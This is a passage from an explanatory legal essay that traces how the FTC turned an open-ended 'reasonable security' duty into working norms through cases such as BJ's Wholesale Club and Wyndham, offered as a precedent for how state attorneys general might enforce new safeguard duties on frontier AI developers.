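# FTC data-security enforcement as a precedent for state frontier AI safeguard duties

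## Open-ended legal duties and the agencies that enforce them

Some laws specify exactly what a company must do, while others require only that it act fairly or take reasonable care. When a legislature writes a duty in such general terms, someone else has to decide later what the duty requires. Who decides, and how, affects what companies end up having to do.

Data security in the United States is a long-running example of an open-ended legal duty. Congress never gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that protects consumers and promotes competition, a general data-security law to enforce. Instead, from 2002 the FTC used a one-line ban on unfair and deceptive business practices against companies that protected customer data poorly. *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*, from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, collects the cases from 2002 to 2024 that relied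 on the ban alone and involved a security flaw or a break-in. In 44 of the 47, the FTC's complaint depended on whether the company's security had been "reasonable", a word that does not appear in the ban.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that impose loosely worded duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The duties concern safeguards, the technical and organizational measures a developer uses to keep a model from causing serious harm, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon. State attorneys general enforce these laws, and the FTC's two decades of enforcing "reasonable" data security may indicate how that enforcement will develop.

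### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a requirement a rule when it specifies the conduct in advance, as in "require two-factor authentication for every remote login." They call it a standard when it names a quality, such as reasonableness, and leaves someone to judge the conduct afterwards, as in "provide reasonable security for personal information." An auditor could check compliance with the two-factor rule in an afternoon, but a company could follow that rule exactly and still keep Social Security numbers in an unencrypted file. The reasonable-security standard covers the unencrypted file, but a company may not learn what the standard requires until it has already violated it.

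An open-textured duty is stated in general words, and enforcers, courts or regulators settle its content later. The most familiar kind is the reasonableness standard, which requires precautions to be sensible given the risk, the cost and what others knew and did.

An agency that enforces an open-ended duty often ends up writing something close to rules. In *LabMD, Inc. versus Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Tjoflat (2018) described the FTC's complaint that a medical laboratory had failed to provide "reasonable and appropriate security". The FTC listed seven groups of missing measures, including penetration tests, staff training, periodic password changes or two-factor authentication for remote users, and operating systems that the vendor still supported. Any of these could be a rule, but the FTC wrote the list after the event and for one company.

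Congress chose general words on purpose. The FTC's Policy Statement on Unfairness (1980) recounts that legislators in 1914 thought a list of unfair practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes, and that a conference report called defining them "an endless task". Congress left that task to the new agency, subject to review by the courts. The Supreme Court wrote in 1931 that the meaning of such phrases must emerge through a "gradual process of judicial inclusion and exclusion". That process depends on judges regularly seeing the agency's cases, but a case that settles may never reach a judge.

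### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act originally banned only unfair methods of competition. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which let the FTC protect consumers directly. The added ban has two branches, unfairness and deception.

A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to the consumer's choices. A company that advertises "industry-standard" security and does not have it has deceived its customers. The FTC needs to show that the company made the promise and that its practices fell short of it.

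Unfairness requires no promise at all. Under Section 5(n), a practice can be unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

In data-security cases the second condition is usually easy to meet because, as the Atlantic Council researchers point out, most consumers cannot audit a company's systems. The argument is then about how bad the injury was or could have been, and what it would have cost to prevent.

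In a 2003 paper, J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described deception as a shortcut. A material falsehood almost never has benefits worth weighing, so the FTC may skip that step, but it must do the full weighing to find a practice unfair. His example is International Harvester, which failed to warn buyers that hot fuel could erupt from its tractors. The accident rate was below 0.001%, so low that the FTC did not think the company's silence had misled anyone. The agency still found the silence unfair because the injuries were grave, a warning would have cost next to nothing, and buyers had no other way to learn of the danger. A very rare harm can therefore satisfy the unfairness test if it is severe and the precaution is inexpensive.

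The three conditions came out of a political fight. When the FTC issued a rule on cigarette advertising in 1964, it named three factors it would consider: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injured consumers or businesses. The Supreme Court cited the factors with apparent approval in 1972 but did not say how to weigh them. The FTC took this to mean it could act on any one of the three. Its boldest attempt came in 1978, when it tried to ban all advertising directed to children because it considered such advertising immoral and contrary to general policies of protecting the young.

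In response, the *Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny". Congress refused to fund it, which shut it down for several days, then restricted its power to base advertising rules on unfairness, and did not reauthorize it for fourteen years. Beales, who calls the 1970s record an abuse, was defending the narrower test he had applied in office, but Tjoflat's opinion gives the same sequence of events.

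In December 1980 the five commissioners sent two senators the letter now known as the Policy Statement on Unfairness. It made consumer injury the main factor and set out the three conditions. The commissioners dropped the "unethical" factor, which they said they had never relied on by itself. Trivial or speculative harm would not count as substantial, but a small harm to many people or a significant risk of concrete harm could. The FTC would weigh such harm against the costs of any remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. Congress wrote the three conditions into the statute in 1994 as Section 5(n), and added that public policy may serve as evidence of unfairness but not as the primary basis for finding it.

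Whether consumer injury alone can make a practice unfair remains in dispute. In the LabMD opinion, Tjoflat read the history to mean that injury is not enough, and that an unfair practice must also offend a well-established policy found in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. That reading is hard to reconcile with the 1980 letter, in which the commissioners wrote that consumer injury "by itself" can be sufficient. They asked for a clear and well-established policy only where the FTC relied heavily on policy to make its case. But Tjoflat wrote for a federal appeals court, and companies in that court's territory can cite the opinion.

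An open-ended duty became more definite over thirty years as the agency overreached, Congress punished it, and the agency then bound itself to a test that Congress later enacted. This was hardly the gradual, case-by-case definition by courts that the Supreme Court had described in 1931.

### From investigation to order

The FTC's procedure explains why most cases settle. Its investigations are generally not public (FTC, 2025). In consumer cases, staff use a civil investigative demand, a formal order that can compel documents, testimony and written answers. If the Commission then has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it may issue a complaint.

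If the company doesn't settle, an administrative law judge holds a trial and issues an initial decision, which either side may appeal to the full Commission. The commissioners who approved the complaint may therefore also decide the appeal. In the LabMD case, the judge dismissed the complaint and the Commission reversed him. A company can go to a federal court of appeals only after the Commission has ruled, and the court gives some deference to the agency's view of what is unfair.

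If the company settles, it signs a consent order in which it accepts binding terms and gives up its right to judicial review, but admits no liability. No court rules on whether its earlier security was unreasonable. The FTC publishes the proposed order for comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final. According to the Atlantic Council research, orders in cybersecurity cases usually last twenty years and typically require the company to build a security program with certain mandatory elements.

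A company that violates a final FTC order is liable for a civil penalty for each violation, though its original conduct carried no such penalty. A federal district court assesses the penalties and may also issue injunctions.

A consent order binds only the company that signed it. If the FTC instead finds a practice unfair or deceptive in a litigated proceeding and issues a final order, the FTC Act lets it seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. Settlements do not trigger this power. A company can learn from a rival's consent order what the FTC would probably demand of it, but it does not face penalties for ignoring that order.

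The FTC could also write rules under Section 18 of the Act, which lets it define particular unfair or deceptive practices in advance. A knowing breach of such a rule carries civil penalties even for a first violation. The process is slow by design. The FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent" and must offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination.

### The limits on FTC remedies

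For a first violation of Section 5 itself, the FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty, and its administrative process can end only in an order to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that to get money for consumers as well, the agency must finish the administrative case and then bring a second case in federal court under Section 19 of the Act. In that second case, which is subject to a three-year time limit, the agency must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". That standard does not suit most security failures, which tend to come from neglect.

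For decades the FTC got around this by using Section 13(b), which lets it go straight to a federal court for an injunction. Many appeals courts had held that a judge who could grant the injunction could also order the defendant to repay consumers or surrender profits, and the agency was bringing dozens of such cases a year. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The FTC had accused Scott Tucker's payday lending business of deception, and a district court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously threw out the award. They reasoned that Section 13(b) refers to injunctions, and that Congress was unlikely to have set the conditions in Section 19 if the FTC could already collect the same money without meeting them. The Court left it to Congress to address complaints that the ruling denied consumers adequate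 redress.

The FTC can still get injunctions in court, collect penalties when a company breaks an order or a Section 18 rule, and obtain money under certain other statutes, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. But in an ordinary first case of careless security, a consent order is often the most it can realistically win, and the order is valuable mainly because a second failure would bring penalties.

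### State attorneys general

Each state's attorney general is its chief legal officer, who advises state agencies and the legislature and acts as "a representative of the public interest" (National Association of Attorneys General, *What Attorneys General Do*). Every state and the District of Columbia has authorized its attorney general to enforce a consumer protection statute, according to the law-school text *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (Open Casebook, 2025). Like the FTC, attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands before they sue.

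State attorneys general often have stronger remedies than the FTC. The association's *Consumer Protection 101* lists injunctions, civil penalties, restitution for consumers and the suspension of licences, though not every state offers all of them. State law can allow penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 does not. Penalty amounts vary, and the National Consumer Law Center (2022) criticized one state's figure of $2,000 as too low. Some attorneys general can also write regulations, and Alaska's attorney general may use them to prohibit new forms of unfairness and deception as they emerge. Attorneys general can settle without first filing a complaint in court, so they, like the FTC, can make law through settlements.

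The resemblance between state and federal law is deliberate. According to a fifty-state survey on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, most state consumer protection statutes derive from three model acts. The FTC worked with the Council of State Governments to draft the one that most states adopted. One version copied the language of Section 5, and statutes of this type became known as "Little FTC Acts". The model act also included an instruction for courts to give "due consideration and great weight" to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret Section 5. By the survey's count, the statutes of 30 states and the District of Columbia contain an instruction of this kind.

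The three states with frontier AI laws all look to federal interpretations, but on different legal grounds. Illinois's consumer fraud statute (815 ILCS 505/2) requires courts to consider the FTC's interpretations. California's unfair competition law has no such clause, but a state court held in 1962 that federal decisions were "more than ordinarily persuasive" because the state and federal laws were so close in wording and purpose.

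New York's general statute used to ban only deceptive acts, while 42 states also banned unfair ones, according to the law firm White & Case. A law enacted in 2025 added unfair and abusive acts, and the governor signed an amendment to it in March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8811* (2026), defines "unfair" almost as Section 5(n) does and gives "substantial injury" the same meaning as in the FTC Act. Another law firm, Hinshaw & Culbertson, explains that only the attorney general may sue over unfair or abusive acts and must normally give the target ten days to respond first.

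These links have two limits. They appear in consumer protection statutes, so they do not by themselves determine how a court should read a separate AI law. They also refer to *interpretations* of Section 5, but most of what the FTC has produced on data security is complaints and consent orders, in which the agency makes an accusation and a company agrees to terms without conceding anything. A state judge can treat such a document as evidence of what the FTC thinks the law requires. It is harder to say whether the document deserves "great weight", because no one outside the agency has tested the FTC's interpretation.

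## BJ's Wholesale Club and the first consent orders

The FTC brought its first data-security cases against companies that had promised to protect their customers' information. On June 27, 2001, an employee of the drug maker Eli Lilly emailed all 669 subscribers to a Prozac.com service that sent scheduled medication reminders, to announce that the service was closing. The email listed every subscriber's address in the "To:" line, where all the other subscribers could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union petitioned the FTC to investigate, and in January 2002 Lilly agreed to settle.

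### The deception cases

Lilly said in its privacy policies that it respected visitors' privacy and had security measures in place, including encryption for information that people sent to its websites. The FTC did not dispute the encryption. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002), it read the policies as a claim that Lilly took steps "appropriate under the circumstances" to protect personal information, and alleged that this was false. The employee had never created such a mailing program, and Lilly did not have anyone experienced review or test it before the email went out.

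The phrase "appropriate under the circumstances" was the FTC's own and does not appear in the policies that the complaint quotes. Commissioner Orson Swindle explained the choice to a House subcommittee in the FTC's *Cybersecurity and Consumer Data* (2003). He said that perfect security does not exist and that breaches happen even to companies that take every reasonable precaution, so the Commission treated Lilly's statements as a promise of reasonable effort. From its first case, the FTC was judging whether a company's security was reasonable, even though its legal claim was that the company had broken a promise.

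The case against Microsoft later that year concerned Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one account. Microsoft had advertised "a high level of Web Security." In *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), the FTC alleged that the company lacked reasonable procedures to prevent and detect unauthorized access, monitor the system for vulnerabilities, and keep the records a security investigation would need. The agency did not allege a break-in or identify a particular technical flaw.

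Swindle drew two principles from these cases. A company can violate the law without a known breach, and a breach does not by itself prove a violation. FTC staff who investigated breaches had "in many instances" decided that no action was warranted. Since the agency generally keeps its investigations private, outsiders mostly learn which practices failed the test and seldom which passed.

Guess, a clothing company, had made a more specific promise, telling online shoppers that their card details were stored "in an unreadable, encrypted format at all times." In February 2002 a visitor to its website used SQL injection to read customers' card numbers in plain text. In this attack, someone types database commands where the site expects an ordinary request, and a badly written site passes them to its database and displays the results. Guess's database held 191,000 card numbers.

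The FTC accused Guess of two deceptions. To show that the encryption claim was false, it only had to compare the claim with what the visitor had seen. It also alleged that Guess had implied it took reasonable precautions but had not taken them, which required evidence that Guess should have known better. *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc., and Guess.com, Inc* (2003) states that security experts had warned about such attacks since at least 1997, that at least one organization had released free defenses in 1998, and that reports of successful attacks had begun in 2000.

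Petco, the pet-supply chain, had told shoppers that entering a card number on its site was "completely safe." A hacker stole card numbers from that site too, and the FTC again cited SQL injection and said simple defenses would have blocked it. Tower Records had settled in 2004, so Petco was the fifth deception case.

### The case against BJ's

BJ's Wholesale Club sold groceries and general merchandise to about 8 million members through some 150 warehouse stores in the eastern United States. When a member paid by card, the store's computers read the magnetic stripe and sent the name, card number and expiration date through BJ's data center to the bank for approval. The store's network also carried data from the wireless scanners that BJ's used to track inventory.

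In late 2003 and early 2004, banks noticed purchases made with counterfeit cards. The real cardholders had shopped at BJ's, and the counterfeits carried the same information BJ's had stored on its computers. The fraud came to several million dollars, and banks and their customers canceled and reissued thousands of cards.

In *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005), the FTC alleged that from November 2003 until February 2004 the company had failed to take reasonable security measures. It listed five failures:

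- BJ's did not encrypt card data, either in transit or when stored on the store network.
- It kept the data in files that anyone could open with a commonly known default user ID and password.
- It did not use readily available measures to limit wireless access to its networks.
- It did not do enough to detect intruders or to investigate security problems.
- It stored card data for up to 30 days after it had any business need for it, which also broke bank rules.

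The FTC wrote that a hacker "could have" entered through the wireless access points, but it did not say how the thieves got the data. Its evidence that the data came from BJ's was the match between the counterfeit cards and the store's files.

The complaint quotes no promise by BJ's and charges only unfairness. The FTC argued that charge in a single paragraph that restates the three statutory conditions, without estimating what consumers lost or what the missing precautions would have cost.

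Much of the financial loss seems to have fallen on banks. Banks and credit unions were pursuing BJ's for the fraudulent purchases and their own expenses, and the outstanding claims totaled about $13 million in May 2005, according to the FTC's announcement. Consumers could not use their cards to reach their credit or their own bank accounts, and they lost time and worried while sorting it out. The theory that this was a substantial injury was plausible under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, under which a small harm to many people can be substantial, but the agency never had to prove it because BJ's settled.

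### Twenty years of assessments

The FTC's order required BJ's to set up a written security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and suited to the company's size and activities and the sensitivity of the data. BJ's had to put someone in charge, identify material risks, design reasonable safeguards against them, test those safeguards, and adjust the program as circumstances changed.

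BJ's also had to hire an independent professional to assess the program within 180 days, and then every two years for twenty years. The assessor had to describe the safeguards, explain why they suited the company and met the order's terms, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection. BJ's had to send the first assessment to the FTC but could keep later ones on file unless the agency asked for them. The order was due to expire on September 20, 2025, or later if the government went to court over a violation.

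The order does not require specific fixes for any of the five failures. It does not tell BJ's to encrypt card data, change default passwords or delete old records, though presumably any competent risk assessment would have led it to do all three. In practice the outside assessor would decide what "reasonable" required, using standards "generally accepted in the profession." This let BJ's adapt as technology changed over two decades, but it gave a court little to enforce if BJ's and the FTC disagreed, a weakness that a federal appeals court cited in ruling against the agency in the LabMD case in 2018.

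### From promises to injury

A deception case must rest on a statement the company made. Every company in the first five cases had made claims about privacy or security on a website, but a store that swipes cards at checkout has less reason to publish any. If the FTC could act only on broken promises, companies could also lower their legal risk by promising less, without making their customers any safer.

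BJ's was a good case for trying the other branch of Section 5, unfairness. Lilly's mistake had embarrassed its subscribers, and Microsoft's case involved no known theft, but BJ's customers had been caught up in millions of dollars of card fraud. Congress had once punished the FTC for its use of unfairness, so such concrete injury probably made the charge safer to bring.

The FTC had already used its unfairness authority against criminals to protect personal data. The examples it gave in *Data Breaches and Identity Theft* (2005) were phishing operations that tricked people into handing over passwords and card numbers. BJ's was a victim of thieves, but the FTC held it responsible for making the theft easy.

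Deborah Platt Majoras, the FTC's chairman, told a Senate panel that the BJ's case was the first in which the agency had alleged that inadequate data security could itself be unfair. She said the case should give businesses "clear notice" to maintain reasonable security, according to InternetNews' *Congress Reacts to Breach Onslaught*. Five days after the announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye told clients in *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* (2005) that the case was the first based solely on a failure to safeguard sensitive information.

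The move extended the FTC's reach to any business holding sensitive consumer data, whatever the business had or hadn't said about security. The duty itself changed much less. The failures alleged against BJ's resemble those alleged against Microsoft and Guess, because the FTC had already been reading a promise of reasonable security into vague statements. If a company fought back, the agency no longer had to prove a promise, but it did have to prove substantial injury, which is hard when nobody can trace stolen data to a fraud. In roughly the last decade covered by the Atlantic Council's research, the FTC began accusing companies of deception and unfairness together.

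### Borrowing from the Safeguards Rule

The security program in these orders came from financial regulation. In 1999 Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which told the FTC and other agencies to set security standards for financial institutions. The FTC's version, the Safeguards Rule, went through the ordinary public comment process. The FTC proposed it in August 2001, received 44 comments and issued the final rule in May 2002. Lilly agreed to its settlement between the proposal and the final rule.

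The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 314.4 Elements* (2003), which sets out what a financial institution's program must contain, requires the institution to look for risks in three areas: employee training and management, information systems, and the handling of attacks and system failures. The Microsoft and BJ's orders list the same three areas in nearly the same words, and Lilly's order has a close variant.

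| | Safeguards Rule | Eli Lilly order | Microsoft order | BJ's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | May 2002 | May 2002 | December 2002 | September 2005 |
| Risks to identify | Reasonably foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Material | Material |
| Contractors | Choose capable ones and bind them by contract | No separate duty | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Review | Regular testing or monitoring | Yearly written review by qualified persons | Independent assessment within a year, then every two years | Independent assessment within 180 days, then every two years |
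| Ban on false security claims | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheduled end | None | May 2022 | December 2022 | September 2025 |

The FTC's order against Microsoft became the template for later orders, and the BJ's order repeats its security program almost word for word. The main omission is the ban on misrepresenting security. Leaving it out made sense because the FTC had not accused BJ's of lying.

Congress had authorized the Safeguards Rule only for financial institutions. A software company and BJ's accepted much the same duties in settlements, plus outside assessments that the rule did not require. On the day the FTC announced the BJ's settlement, Majoras asked the Senate to consider extending the rule to companies of every kind, with civil penalties for violations. In the same testimony, the FTC maintained that Section 5 already required companies to secure sensitive data when failing to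 do so was likely to cause substantial injury.

The two positions are consistent, since a new law would have added penalties and removed the need to prove injury in each case. But a company in BJ's position could fairly ask how it was supposed to know about a general duty that the FTC was still asking Congress to enact.

The FTC kept copying from the Safeguards Rule. In 2007 it settled with Guidance Software, which sold tools for investigating computer break-ins, and for the first time ordered a company to choose its service providers carefully and require them by contract to protect data. The Atlantic Council researchers found this surprising, because no service provider had caused the breach. The clause closely follows the rule's contractor provision, which the earlier orders had left out. The FTC was apparently using the settlement to bring its standard order into line with the rule.

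In 2005 the FTC praised the rule for avoiding technical requirements that might quickly become obsolete. It later decided that companies needed more detail, and its amended *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) added provisions on access controls, authentication and encryption.

### What 47 complaints have in common

Atlantic Council researchers studied what the FTC has treated as unreasonable data security. They began with 306 consumer-protection cases the agency had tagged "privacy and security" and narrowed them to 47, the first of which is Microsoft. They left out Eli Lilly, which arose from an employee's email mistake, and cases that also relied on the Safeguards Rule or the children's privacy law. They then read the 44 complaints that depended on reasonableness and sorted the alleged failures into types.

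The most common allegation was storing data unencrypted, which appeared in 20 complaints. Seventeen faulted a company for leaving well-known vulnerabilities open and 14 for poor control of network access. Staff training came up in 12, security testing in 11, and weak passwords and keeping data too long in 10 each. Failure to use multifactor authentication, which requires something beyond a password, appeared in only three, all between 2022 and 2024.

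The counts are approximate. BJ's is missing from the list of companies that stored data unencrypted, although the FTC accused it of that. The researchers also date the first complaints about passwords and credentials to 2006, which overlooks the default passwords at BJ's in 2005. These small errors don't affect the general pattern. Four of the five failures at BJ's belong to types that the FTC was still citing in the 2020s, and the fifth, an open wireless network, came up again at the retailers DSW and TJX and the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's.

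The researchers also looked at how the FTC argues that a practice is unreasonable. Among other evidence, the agency cites expert warnings, common knowledge in the industry or well-publicized attacks on others to show that the risk was foreseeable. It also considers the price of the remedy. The FTC told TRENDnet, a maker of internet-connected cameras, that free software for securing stored login credentials had been available since 2008. Negligence arguments ordinarily make the same two points, that the company could have foreseen the danger and could have prevented it cheaply.

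The remaining kind of evidence, the FTC's own earlier cases, is more debatable. In 2022, the agency accused the alcohol-delivery company Drizly of handling passwords and access keys carelessly and cited its 2018 complaint against Uber, which had described the same mistakes. The Uber complaint shows that Drizly had a public warning, but not that Uber had broken the law, since Uber settled and no court ruled on the allegations.

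### How repetition made a norm

SQL injection is the clearest example of how protection against a single flaw became a norm. In the Guess complaint, the FTC had to explain the attack and establish, year by year, that the industry knew about it. By the time of Petco, it could simply call such attacks "commonly known". The Atlantic Council researchers counted nine complaints that cite the flaw. Those against Guess and Petco were followed by complaints against the payment processor CardSystems, Guidance Software, the clothing brand Life is Good, the electronics seller Genica, the identity-protection company LifeLock, the payroll company Ceridian and the online shop CafePress.

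In its 2011 complaint against Ceridian, the FTC described the danger as "commonly known in the information technology industry," the same words it had used against Guess eight years earlier. By then the claim was easier to believe, partly because of the FTC's own cases. When the FTC accused CafePress, nearly two decades after Guess, the company could hardly have argued that it had no warning.

The FTC's expectations for passwords developed less directly. The BJ's case involved an obviously bad practice, using a default login that outsiders knew. In 2008 the FTC acted against the data company Reed Elsevier for letting its customers choose credentials that were easy to guess, and cited expert warnings going back to the late 1990s. It later raised the same issue about administrators' passwords at Twitter, Drizly and the software company Blackbaud. Over time, the FTC came to expect companies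 to set rules for everyone's passwords.

The FTC also dropped a norm. In four complaints between 2008 and 2011, it faulted companies for not making people change their passwords periodically. Research then suggested that forced changes did not improve security, and in 2016 the FTC published a blog post urging organizations to rethink them. The researchers found no later complaint that lists the practice. The correction was sensible, and quick compared with amending a regulation. But a company that had signed an order in 2010 and based its password policy on the FTC's allegations would have had to notice the blog post to learn of the change.

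The FTC also drew on its cases to publish guidance for businesses. It released a fact sheet on common website vulnerabilities with the Guess settlement, and in 2007 it published *Protecting Personal Information*, a general guide with five steps: know what personal data you have, keep only what you need, protect it, dispose of the rest properly, and plan for incidents. Following the second step would have prevented one of BJ's five failures.

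In its 2015 guide, *Start with Security*, the FTC drew ten lessons from more than 50 data-security settlements and illustrated them with the companies' alleged mistakes. Guess, for example, had allegedly not tested its website for a well-known flaw. The FTC acknowledged that no court had made findings in these cases and that the orders bound only the companies that had signed them, but it encouraged every other business to learn from the cases.

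### Whether the settlements amount to a common law

In 2014, the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that the FTC had produced the equivalent of common law, the law that judges build up case by case. They observed that privacy lawyers studied the agency's complaints and settlements much as other lawyers study court decisions, and advised their clients accordingly. The FTC stayed broadly consistent with its past cases and moved in small steps from enforcing companies' promises to enforcing baseline standards. The Atlantic Council researchers adopt the term "common law" and report that companies under no order have looked to the FTC's orders to guide their own security.

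Gerard Stegmaier and Wendell Bartnick, two practicing lawyers, argued in 2013 that this material did not tell companies clearly enough what the law required of them. The hotel company Wyndham made a similar argument in court. The early cases give that argument some support. The FTC charged that BJ's practices "taken together" fell short of reasonable security, and it used the same phrase about Microsoft's. A company that had fixed three of the five problems at BJ's could not tell from the complaint whether the FTC might still bring a case against it.

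Gus Hurwitz, a law professor, challenged the comparison to common law in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016). Courts develop common law by deciding disputes between opposing parties, and they publish reasons that later courts can follow, distinguish or reject. In most data-security cases, the FTC chose the target, wrote the complaint and negotiated the result. Published court decisions also include cases the defendant won, which show where liability stops. The FTC's closed investigations could have shown this too, but the agency seldom publishes them.

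Solove and Hartzog were mainly describing how lawyers and companies behave, and the evidence favors them on that point. Hurwitz is more persuasive about how the standard came to be. In Guidance Software, the FTC added a clause about service providers even though no service provider was at fault, which an appellate judge could not easily have done. The settlements are probably best understood as a detailed and fairly reliable guide to what the FTC will object to. They don't establish whether a court would agree with the FTC, and very few companies were willing to pay to litigate that question.

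William McGeveran, also a law professor, made this dispute somewhat less pressing in *The Duty of Data Security* (2019). He compared security requirements from many sources, including federal and state law and private industry standards, and found that they had converged on much the same duty. Companies must assess their risks and adopt proportionate safeguards, and certain practices are bad enough to violate almost any version of that duty.

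The early history of the orders fits this account. The FTC told the Senate in 2005 that the Safeguards Rule reflected widely accepted principles, similar to the security guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had issued in 2002. Swindle had led the American delegation that helped draft those guidelines. Banks also had rules about storing card data, which BJ's had broken before the FTC investigated it. A retailer in 2005 could therefore have learned most of what "reasonable" meant from a competent security consultant, without reading any consent orders. The FTC could enforce such a general standard largely because an established profession had already worked out much of its meaning. An enforcer in a younger field would have to supply more of that meaning itself.

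## Wyndham and the fair-notice defense

In June 2012 the FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham over three data breaches. Wyndham argued that Section 5's ban on unfair practices does not cover data security and that, even if it does, the FTC had never told companies what security the law required. The second argument is a fair-notice defense, which comes from the Constitution's Due Process Clause. That clause bars the government from punishing people under a law too unclear for them to know what it forbids.

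Wyndham lost on both points in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Judge Thomas Ambro's opinion for a three-judge panel, *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), is unusually explicit about what a company could learn from the FTC's guidance, complaints and settlements.

### The three break-ins

Wyndham licensed its brand to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel kept guests' names, addresses and card details in a property management system, and Wyndham linked all these systems to its own network in Phoenix. An intruder who got into one hotel's system could try to reach the others.

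In April 2008 hackers broke into the local network of a Phoenix hotel. They guessed user IDs and passwords until they got into an administrator account on Wyndham's network, and sent unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts to a domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers used an administrator account again to take the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. According to the FTC, Wyndham noticed only two months later, after customers complained of fraudulent charges, and then found malware from the first attack on the systems of more than thirty hotels. A third intrusion in late 2009 exposed about 69,000 customers of 28 hotels. Wyndham learned of it in January 2010, after cardholders complained to a credit card company.

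The FTC put the total at over 619,000 consumers and at least $10.6 million in fraud. It alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card data in readable text and did not use firewalls to separate the hotels' systems from its own network and the internet. At one hotel, the user ID and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. Another hotel connected to the network with an operating system that had not received a security update in over three years. Wyndham lacked an adequate inventory of the computers on its network, so it could not trace the source of at least one attack. The FTC also faulted Wyndham's control of outside vendors' access, its efforts to detect intruders and its response to the earlier break-ins.

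Wyndham's privacy policy had promised "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls, so the FTC accused it of deception as well as unfairness. Wyndham asked the district court to dismiss both claims. The judge refused, but let Wyndham appeal the unfairness ruling immediately.

### Whether unfairness covers data security

Wyndham argued that the three conditions in Section 5(n) are not enough, and that "unfair" also requires something like unscrupulous or unethical conduct. Ambro agreed that the conditions might not be the whole test. Congress wrote that the FTC may not call a practice unfair "unless" it meets them, which leaves open whether a practice that meets them is always unfair. But he rejected Wyndham's extra requirements. The Supreme Court had already declined in 1972 to make unethical conduct essential. Even if "unfair" meant "not equitable", a dictionary definition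 Wyndham cited, the allegations met that test. A company does not treat customers equitably if it attracts them by promising security, spends too little to fulfill that promise and keeps the profits.

That answer relied on the privacy policy, even though the deception claim was not part of the appeal. The FTC had argued that guests could not reasonably avoid the harm, in part because the policy misled them, and Wyndham did not contest this. In a footnote, Ambro left open whether guests could have avoided the harm if Wyndham had promised nothing. BJ's had made no promise that the FTC could point to, so the ruling does not fully support the FTC's theory in that case.

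Wyndham also argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. Ambro found no authority for this. The law often holds a company responsible for a crime that it made easier and could have foreseen, and Wyndham did not claim that the intrusions were unforeseeable. It also warned that the FTC would next regulate the locks on hotel room doors and sue supermarkets over banana peels. Ambro called this alarmist and replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

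Wyndham's best argument on authority was probably that Congress would not have needed to give the FTC specific powers over data if the agency already had a general one. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress passed three laws that gave the FTC such powers, covering the data practices of children's websites, the security of financial institutions and the disposal of consumer data. Ambro answered that these laws *required* the FTC to write rules, and that some made its task easier. The children's privacy law, for example, let it avoid the slow rulemaking process that Section 5 normally involves.

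Wyndham also pointed to the FTC's requests to Congress for more authority. Ambro found that the agency's statements in 1998 and 2000 concerned much broader privacy policies, such as letting people review and correct their data. In 2011, two FTC officials had told Congress that unreasonable security could be unfair. This settled the question of the FTC's authority but left open whether companies had fair warning of how the agency would use it.

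### How much notice the law requires

How much notice due process requires depends on the kind of law and on who has final authority to interpret it. Ambro distinguished several situations.

| What the court applies | Who settles its meaning | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal statute | The court | The court's reading must not be "unexpected and indefensible" in light of earlier law |
| A civil statute that regulates business | The court | The statute must not be so vague that it is "no rule or standard at all" |
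| A statute that an agency enforces without special power to create duties | The court, which respects the agency's view as far as it persuades | About the same as for other civil statutes |
| A statute whose gaps the agency may fill | The agency, within reason | "Ascertainable certainty" of what the agency requires |
| An agency's own regulation | The agency, within reason | "Ascertainable certainty" of the agency's interpretation |

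Ambro gave two reasons for the stricter test in the last two rows. First, courts look for the best reading of a law, but an agency that receives deference can choose any reasonable reading, including one that demands more of companies. Second, agencies are harder to predict. A lawyer can guess how a court will rule by applying its methods in advance, but an agency may rely on technical expertise or on the politics of the president in office.

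Wyndham wanted the stricter test. In the district court, it had argued that the FTC could regulate data security only through published rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Part II* (2014) recounts. On appeal, it called that description of its position a straw man and said the FTC could proceed however it liked as long as it gave adequate notice.

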